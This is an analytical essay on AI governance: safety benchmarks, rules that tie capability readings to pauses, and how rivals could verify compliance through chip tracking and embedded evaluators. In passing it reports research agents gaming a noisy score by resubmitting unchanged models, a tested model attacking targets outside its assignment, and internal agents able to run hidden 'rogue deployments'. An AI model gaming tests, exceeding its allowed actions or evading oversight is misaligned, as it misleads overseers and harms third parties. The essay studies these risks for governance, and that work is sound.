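Another approach is to measure how quickly researchers can fix known faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could fix ten such faults.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
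| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | carries out a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | under pressure, asserts something it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support |
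| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | satisfies the measure of success instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it should express doubt |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents saw each other's scores before trying again.

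Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half of the gap. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. This avoids the main fault that Ren and colleagues found, because a method can't score well just by making the model more capable.

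The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements mostly persisted in audits that simulated longer conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not carry over to other tests. A shared safety measure based on a single test would risk the same problem.

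Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might give it a higher score. Human developers could do the same with any noisy safety test, so an agreement would need to limit the number of attempts or count them all.

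The study's most relevant result for a shared measure comes from a more realistic trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI score 156) worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI score 158). Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in behavioural audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. A weaker system therefore made a stronger one safer, which would have to keep happening for automated safety research to keep up with capability. But two ECI points is less than two months of progress and smaller than the usual error in a score, so the trial does not show how large a difference in capability the method can handle.

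Partly repairing a failure does not make a system safe. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents can't work on failures that nobody has a test for, and that some serious failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time. Experiments on those failures would take much longer, and safety could improve more slowly than capability.

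### Whether safety benchmarks would attract researchers in rival countries

Supporters of safety benchmarks argue that a clear, public score would draw more researchers into the field, particularly in China. Researchers can build careers on beating a well-known benchmark, even if they have no contact with people worried about catastrophic AI risks. If this works, the rivals would develop a common technical language before their governments reached any agreement.

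There is some indirect evidence that a company may be willing to compete on safety tests even when it won't discuss its governance. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more about its models' misaligned tendencies than its peers did. But Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute still urges it to publish a full safety framework. The Index panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so Chinese and American experts can at least grade the same companies.

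Taking part can require few resources. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, and the models they trained included Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, which anyone can download, so a laboratory in either country could repeat much of the work. Language is more of an obstacle. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that did not use English or Latin characters, and a Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether results in English apply to its own users.

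None of this shows that a benchmark has caused anyone to take up safety research. Alibaba may test its models because Chinese regulators or customers expect it to. Attracting researchers with benchmarks could also be harmful, because if a benchmark mainly tracks capability, people competing on it would be doing capability research under the label of safety. The argument is therefore strongest for tests of specific failures that also check whether capability has risen, whereas Chen and colleagues checked only whether it had fallen.

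### Why no current measure gives the safety level

No existing measure could serve as the safety level in the pacing model. Benchmarks describe how particular models behave and the Index describes how companies behave, but neither shows how capable a system could become before current safety methods stopped working.

Researchers could get closer by applying the same safety method to a series of increasingly capable models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method closes 70% of the gap for deception at 150 ECI points, 60% at 155 and 50% at 160. If rivals had agreed to require at least 60%, the safety level for deception would be 155. They could repeat this for every known failure and use the lowest result. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are a first step, but each covers only one or two sizes, and larger models are not always more capable.

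The result would still be an upper limit, because it would leave out failures that nobody has discovered, institutions that can't cope, and models that behave well only because they recognise a test. It would also depend on the required 60%, which the rivals would have to set by judging how much risk is acceptable, a question that experiments can't settle. And it could not extend past the most capable model available for testing, so developers at the frontier would learn that they had passed the safety level only after building a system above it.

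## Rules that tie a reading to a response

A reading restrains rivals only if someone has to act on it. A rule that creates this duty has five parts: a trigger, a party with the authority to declare that a reading has reached it, a required action, a list of who must take that action, and a way for the duty to end. If rivals agree only to "pause at 169.5 ECI points", they have not settled whose score counts, whether a developer at 157 must also pause, or who decides when work can resume.

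The main proposals fill in these parts differently.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who declares it | Required action | Who must act | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails tests for dangerous abilities | Developer, auditor or regulator | Stop work on that model and similar ones | All participating developers | Developers reach a safety threshold |
| Compute shares | None; the shares apply from the start, and capability readings adjust them | Government, with outside auditors | Reserve compute for customers and published safety research | Leading US companies | Government changes the shares |
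| Age limit | A model is less than nine months old | Auditors | Keep it out of AI research | Leading US companies | The model turns nine months old |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk exceeds about 1% a month | Outside assessors | Reduce the risk, by slowing down or otherwise | Each company separately | The estimate falls |
| Plan A | A model would exceed a joint capability ceiling | The US and Chinese governments | Don't build it | Developers in both countries, later everywhere | Both governments raise the ceiling |
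| Two-month halt | METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months | An independent body | Halt | OpenAI at first | Left open |
| Breakout limit | Dangerous AI is less than two to three years away for a cheat | The body that oversees the pause | Stop, and delete models above the limit | Everyone | The body moves the limit |

### Pausing together after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a five-step procedure for a joint pause. First, developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to make biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. The first developer then secures its model, finds out why it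 failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once developers meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the level that set off the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back related research papers. They could therefore never publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of their best models, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

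The procedure has four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
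| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett want the law to eventually require pausing, but they think a shared auditor is close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Competitors who agree to hold back may break American or European competition law, whereas an auditor can tell each of them about a failed test without them talking to one another. A developer bound by a contract can also pay the penalty and carry on. In 2023, only ARC Evals, now METR, seemed able to act as the shared auditor.

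The scheme doesn't define how badly a model must do to fail, or how similar another model must be before its developer has to pause. A pause could also be followed by a jump in capability if developers use it to refine their methods on small models and then return to large ones.

### Limits on how companies use their compute

Some rules apply all the time, not only after an alarm. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of AI forecasters, proposed four ways for the US government to slow American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies may use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers.

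The second option would let training continue slowly. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with few exceptions. A company that hid capability research in the safety share would pay the whole cost of it and give the results to its competitors. The group suggests starting the safety share at 5% and raising it once the published work seems to advance safety more than capability.

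The government would then check whether the shares were working by measuring the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, with something like the ECI, and would change the shares if progress was too fast. A three-point error in the score would do less harm here than at a fixed trigger, because it would make a percentage slightly wrong instead of causing a mistaken halt. But the AI Futures Project concedes that constant shares gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when the time is worth less.

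The third option is an age limit. Companies could use an AI system to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, their AI research assistants would be about 10 points behind the frontier. If the pace doubled, they would be 21 points behind, so the rule tightens when progress speeds up. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to restrict research only slightly. But auditors would have to judge what counts as help with research, and a company that keeps updating a model could dispute when its training finished.

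### Where a risk ceiling of 1% a month comes from

The fourth option would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling.

The AI Futures Project derives an illustrative ceiling from the stage between AI that fully automates coding and AI that surpasses top experts at almost every mental task. It supposes that this stage would last a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It guesses that regulation could cut the chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies use up that 40% equally over the same 18 months, the monthly risk x that each may run satisfies

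(1 − x)^(3 × 18) = 0.6,

so x is about 0.94%, or roughly 1%.

The monthly ceiling also has a flaw, because it allows more total risk the longer the stage lasts, and regulation would probably extend the stage beyond 18 months. If it lasted 30 months, three companies that each ran a 1% risk each month would together create a 60% chance of catastrophe. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.6%.

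Even the original figure is extremely high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group still expects companies to struggle to achieve 1%, because AI would be changing so quickly.

Unlike fixed compute shares, a risk ceiling would reward a company for using a slower but safer method. But it needs more judgement than the other three options. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The estimates it needs don't exist yet, since METR's risk report on leading companies gives no probabilities.

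### Plan A and the missing decision procedure

A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had published an international plan, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

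In the scenario, both countries declare their chips and temporarily stop training new models. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains that the countries raise the ceiling together at the same rate, then pause again in the mid-2030s when AI matches the most brilliant people. The countries use these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The plan avoids a permanent halt because treaties eventually break down and a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. An estimate in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives the deal around a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening, and puts the chance that a secret project surpasses top experts before 2040 without anyone noticing at about 10%.

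The plan gives much less detail on how the two governments would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes an episode that the plan sets in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents argue by phone until China gives way. The critic objects that agreements exist to narrow such disputes, and that neither country would sign one without knowing how to settle them.

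The objection matters because the plan's final penalty is severe. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the other country could seize them. If the deal fails, each country destroys its own chips so that its rival cannot take them. The critic argues that radar can show both sides that a nuclear attack has begun, whereas a warning about AI would come from experts who often disagree.

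One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to leave most decisions to case-by-case bargaining. The author argued that open research and the threat to destroy chips would improve on the present situation even without a formal procedure. That may be true if the deal survives, but the deal is more likely to fail without a procedure. An agreed measure could settle some disputes in advance, such as whether a model is above the ceiling. It would not have settled the 2031 dispute, which was about a new method whose danger no existing test could measure.

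### A halt at a two-month time horizon

A 2026 proposal would replace one of OpenAI's triggers with a single number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for AI that improves itself. One of the two signs of this level is a fivefold acceleration in model development that lasts several months. If "several" means six, the field would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years before the trigger took effect. The framework doesn't define how to measure the acceleration, and OpenAI decides whether it has happened. Anthropic has used a twofold acceleration as its threshold.

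The alternative is to halt when an independent body determines that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The proposer calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a definite commitment.

The trigger, two months of full-time work, is about 335 hours. In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, four or five doublings short of the trigger. At METR's estimates of 89 to 131 days per doubling, the frontier would reach it 13 to 19 months after that reading, some time in 2027. This is less than the two years of preparation the proposer hoped for.

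The larger problem is that nobody can yet measure a two-month horizon. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, and the trigger is about 11 times as long as that. The reading would also depend on details that the rule doesn't cover, such as how to score cheating. When METR counted cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was already at least four-fifths of the trigger. A usable version of the rule would have to specify the tasks, the scoring, and what happens if the test can't produce a result in time.

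### Setting the limit by breakout time

Another proposal, written shortly before the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, would base the permitted level on how long it would take to build gravely dangerous AI, such as a system that improves itself without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. The level would be set so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the agreement would still need two to three years. This period is called the breakout time, an idea borrowed from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

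The argument for setting the limit well below the dangerous level is that even a harmless level of capability can be too close to it. Each better system helps to build the next, so the last fifth of the way may take less time than the fifth before it. A limit just below the dangerous level would give inspectors very little time to catch cheating. Because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain, the proposer asks for a margin of two to three years to be confident of at least one.

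Such a limit might already be below the most capable models. Suppose dangerous AI is at about 188 ECI points, which is a year and a half ahead of GPT-6 Astra at the recent pace. A cheater gaining 14 points a year would take at least two years to get there only if it started at 160 or lower, and at least three only if it started at 146 or lower. Astra is already above both, at 167. The proposer accepts this consequence and suggests that developers destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models.

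Deleting models can't lower everyone's starting point below the best model anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, scored 157.3, which in this illustration is 2.2 years from danger. To extend that to three years, the agreement would also have to limit chips so that a cheater starting from Kimi K3 could advance only about 10 points a year. Chip limits and capability limits can therefore partly replace each other.

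The proposal would also let the body in charge lower the limit later, for instance if someone leaked a more efficient training method. But breakout time is forecast rather than measured, so two countries could agree on every current score and still disagree by years about how far away the danger is.

### What different triggers do to leaders and followers

A fixed ceiling benefits whoever is behind. Suppose one developer is at 167 ECI points, another is at 157.3 and the ceiling is 169.5. At 14 points a year, the leader must stop after two months, while the follower can continue for more than ten and catch up, erasing a lead of about eight months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes limits on the scale of AI training, lists the loss of America's technological lead as one of the agreement's drawbacks. The follower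 also races until it catches up in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

If everyone must stop where they are, the leader keeps its advantage. Coordinated pausing could preserve that advantage or reduce it, depending on what counts as a similar model. A follower whose model is ten points behind must pause too if its model counts as similar, but can use the pause to catch up if it doesn't.

This also determines who gains from a false alarm. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a laggard might do so to catch up. Each danger arises under a different version of the rule, so negotiators should choose the version first and then make sure that the party it favours can't declare on its own that the trigger has been met.

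A relative trigger, such as the nine-month age limit, moves with the frontier or with a rival. If each company may use only its own old models for research, the leader still has better research assistants than a follower, but that advantage largely disappears if companies can also use one another's. A country that slows down alone could also use a relative trigger, speeding up again if its rival gets too close. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and resume if necessary. Such a condition limits what the leader can lose, but it also means the follower can expect the race to restart if it catches up.

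Adjustable triggers cope better with surprises, such as a correction to the test or a sudden gain in efficiency, but nobody knows in advance what they have agreed to. Each time the two governments in Plan A discussed raising the ceiling, the leader would want to raise it sooner and the follower would want time to catch up. Rivals could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on how the trigger will change, as with a compute limit that halves every nine months.

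### Who experts think should set the thresholds

Experts mostly reject letting one side make these decisions alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists from governments, companies, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
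|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed less about what should happen next. The statement that capability thresholds should determine when development pauses was among the most divisive, and over a fifth neither agreed nor disagreed with it. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, which Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which is easy to agree with when nobody has defined "sufficiently".

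People from companies were also less keen on the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold, rating it 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and fewer than half of the people they invited took part, so the results are more useful for showing where people disagree than for choosing a number.

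### When OpenAI declared its own model "Critical"

OpenAI has since shown how a company can act when it controls every part of the rule. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the next level, "Critical". Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began to release the model two days later.

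The declaration led OpenAI to restrict Astra's use rather than withhold the model. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards over time.

The OpenAI case is some evidence that a company will declare that a trigger has been met even when doing so limits what it can sell, but it doesn't show that a company would do so if the trigger required it to stop. OpenAI had defined the level, judged the evidence and decided which safeguards were good enough, and none of its competitors had to do anything in response.

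Restricting customers also deals with only part of the danger. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unprompted attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These figures don't describe the filtered version that the public uses, but they matter whenever a company uses such a model without those filters.

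A company can also make its rule depend on its competitors. The second version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change first, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause helps OpenAI avoid being the only careful developer, which is the outcome each developer in the stag hunt fears most. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards.

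## How a rival's figures can be checked

Suppose rivals have agreed to build nothing above 169.5 ECI points, and one company reports a score of 160. The report could mislead the others in three ways. The model might actually score 172. The score might be correct for the model the company sells, while a better model it uses internally scores 172. Or every model the company has declared might be below the cap, while a secret project trains another one elsewhere.

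When a rival reports a figure, the others need to know whether it is true, whether it describes the rival's best model, and whether the rival is hiding another project. They can often check a score by repeating the test. Someone has to look inside the company to find its best model, and ruling out a hidden project means accounting for the chips that could be running it.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each run their own safety tests on the other's public models, so neither had to take the other's results on trust. But by the time they published their findings, both had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which the tests did not cover.

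Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments could check one another's compliance. They assume that political leaders want an agreement to work, but that a state with large resources may try to cheat. They consider three goals: finding AI chips, showing that nobody has used them for a large training run, and certifying the results of model tests.

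### Finding the chips

The simplest method is to send inspectors to data centres, where they would count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology and could start almost immediately, but each country would have to let foreigners into sensitive sites, which states have often refused to do.

A rival could also learn roughly where a chip is without entering the building. Servers around the world would send the chip messages and time its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

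Each reply carries a signature made with a secret key stored in the chip. Someone who extracts the key can use the chip elsewhere while another device signs the replies from the permitted location. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper, warns in its *Summary* that today's chips can't protect their keys from a well-resourced attacker.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a cheater may not need a large data centre. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the production line.

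Chip tracking also has to start with a count of the chips that countries already own. If a country has a million chips and the count misses 2%, the 20,000 uncounted chips could fill four sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think sites of that size could matter if several of them train a model together. Errors in the first count therefore limit how reliable chip tracking can be, and smuggling makes that count less accurate.

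### Showing that no large training run took place

A data centre's operator can show that it hasn't carried out a forbidden training run by accounting for all the work its chips did. The operator logs this work, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for such a run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A forbidden training run takes 2 million, and the operator can prove what the chips did for 6 million. The remaining 1.2 million are too few for a violation. But five such data centres would have 6 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for three forbidden runs if the operator can split each run across sites. Better algorithms could also make a violation possible. If they halve the compute needed every nine months, the forbidden run would take only 1 million chip-hours after nine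 months, and a single data centre's unexplained hours would be enough.

Inspectors could check the log by repeating some of the jobs it lists. If 1% of the logged jobs are false, repeating 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false job. However, whoever repeats a job needs its code and data, so both countries would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

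Other methods reveal less. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but limit each group's outside connection so that it is fast enough for text but too slow for efficient training across groups. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Inspectors would still need access to the building, and a limit designed for pre-training may not stop other ways of improving a model.

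Inspectors could also try to recognise training from a site's power use. This is difficult if the operator is trying to disguise the training, although a period of access to the code would help inspectors learn the pattern of power use that each kind of work produces.

A more ambitious design adds a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could check the chip's memory against the work its owner declared, or control which other chips it connects to. A casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

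### Certifying a rival's test results

A country that tests a rival's model has to know it is testing the right one. It also wants to keep its questions secret so the rival can't train on them, while the rival wants to keep its model secret.

One way to check a rival's figures is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. It could also confirm that the model being tested is the one in use, which would expose a developer that submitted a weaker model. Companies have begun to use confidential testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But existing chips may not keep such secrets from a foreign government.

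Confirming that the tested model is the one in use shows that the score is true, but the rival might have a better model hidden from inspectors. Chip logs would help, because inspectors with a record of every large training run could ask to test every resulting model.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal a secret project that no inspected device would detect. They think governments could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because wide physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Most of their other methods need years of research.

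### What might be feasible, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a similar conclusion. The agreement is not fully independent, since Scher co-wrote the report.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions. They assume that developers will be able to train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly make each chip more useful. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. A method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

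Research on verifying AI agreements has found that governments could verify many of them without speculative technology, although some would require large investments. It also found that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons will probably remain very hard to verify, for both political and technical reasons, and that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

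The table gives Harack and colleagues' estimates for one example of each kind of agreement they considered, except regulation, which has two.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
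| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to slow down depends mainly on regulating data centres. Harack and colleagues think nobody can verify compliance with such rules today, but that this could become possible within a few years if governments install special hardware in data centres and build one data centre that both sides have verified. That data centre would repeat or analyse parts of each side's work without revealing the contents.

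Those few years begin only when governments make a serious effort. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if it succeeds, the new hardware could arrive after the change it is meant to help control. Inspectors could cover part of the gap, but only in countries that let them in.

### What nuclear inspectors' tools could do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long checked what governments declare. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through 24 of the agency's tools and looks for equivalents in AI. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and information from other sources. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to agree with evidence that the state doesn't control.

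Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates how feasible each one is. She rates a public database of AI news, patents, research papers and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by developers, which could include their compute use and incidents. She gives a low rating to a required list of all the hardware in each data centre, because this needs an international body with the power to demand the list.

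The tools that are easiest to introduce are the least likely to reveal a hidden project. A database of public information won't contain a well-kept secret, and a cheating developer can leave the project out of its voluntary report. The hardware list would help most, and the weaker tools could make it harder to falsify. For example, if shipping records show that 50,000 chips went to a company that listed only 40,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 10,000.

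Nuclear inspection methods apply only partly to AI, because many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips in a similar way, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy without changing the number of chips.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before or after its release. An evaluator embedded in a company could watch training, examine unreleased models and interview the people who build them, and so would have a better chance of finding the company's best model.

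METR has shown how much outsiders can learn this way. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information on how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to stop it. It expected stronger rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

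METR assessed whole companies over a period instead of testing a single model at its release. It considers this approach more promising for assessing such risks. The approach also suits a shared measure because a company can't avoid the assessment by delaying a release.

A second METR investigation shows how much a measure of AI progress can change when it includes unreleased models. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer,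 unreleased models.

The difference from public information was even larger. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump but no lasting change in pace. A rival that relied on public scores could therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR estimated more broadly that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that the index, which covers tasks whose results are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement. The public can't examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers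 go faster. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, but a rival would still have to trust METR's judgement.

Outsiders can also check whether a company's evidence supports its claims. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it relied on sampled too few people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared a draft of its own internal review. A rival that saw only the final report could not have checked it as thoroughly.

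### What the evaluators may see, and who hears from them

Evaluators described as "embedded" can have much narrower access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.

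Apollo may publish its own conclusions in two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

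OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic of the programme told the station that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Under these terms, Apollo can check claims about the models it sees but is unlikely to discover one that nobody has mentioned.

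Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has given each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. This would be a problem for a shared measure even if every assessor were fully independent, because their results would not be comparable.

The evaluations are also not designed to inform rivals. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and the other assessments are meant to inform the company and the public. None of the published terms gives a competitor or a foreign government a right to the full results, so a rival would see only what the evaluator may publish.

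Companies want to limit publication partly because they fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes proposals to have company staff watch the evaluators and to ban anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would make it harder for one team to measure two rivals by the same method. Separate teams could make the same comparison only if they agreed on the method and had equal access.

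Payment can also reduce trust. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to be its first embedded evaluator, and that Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models.

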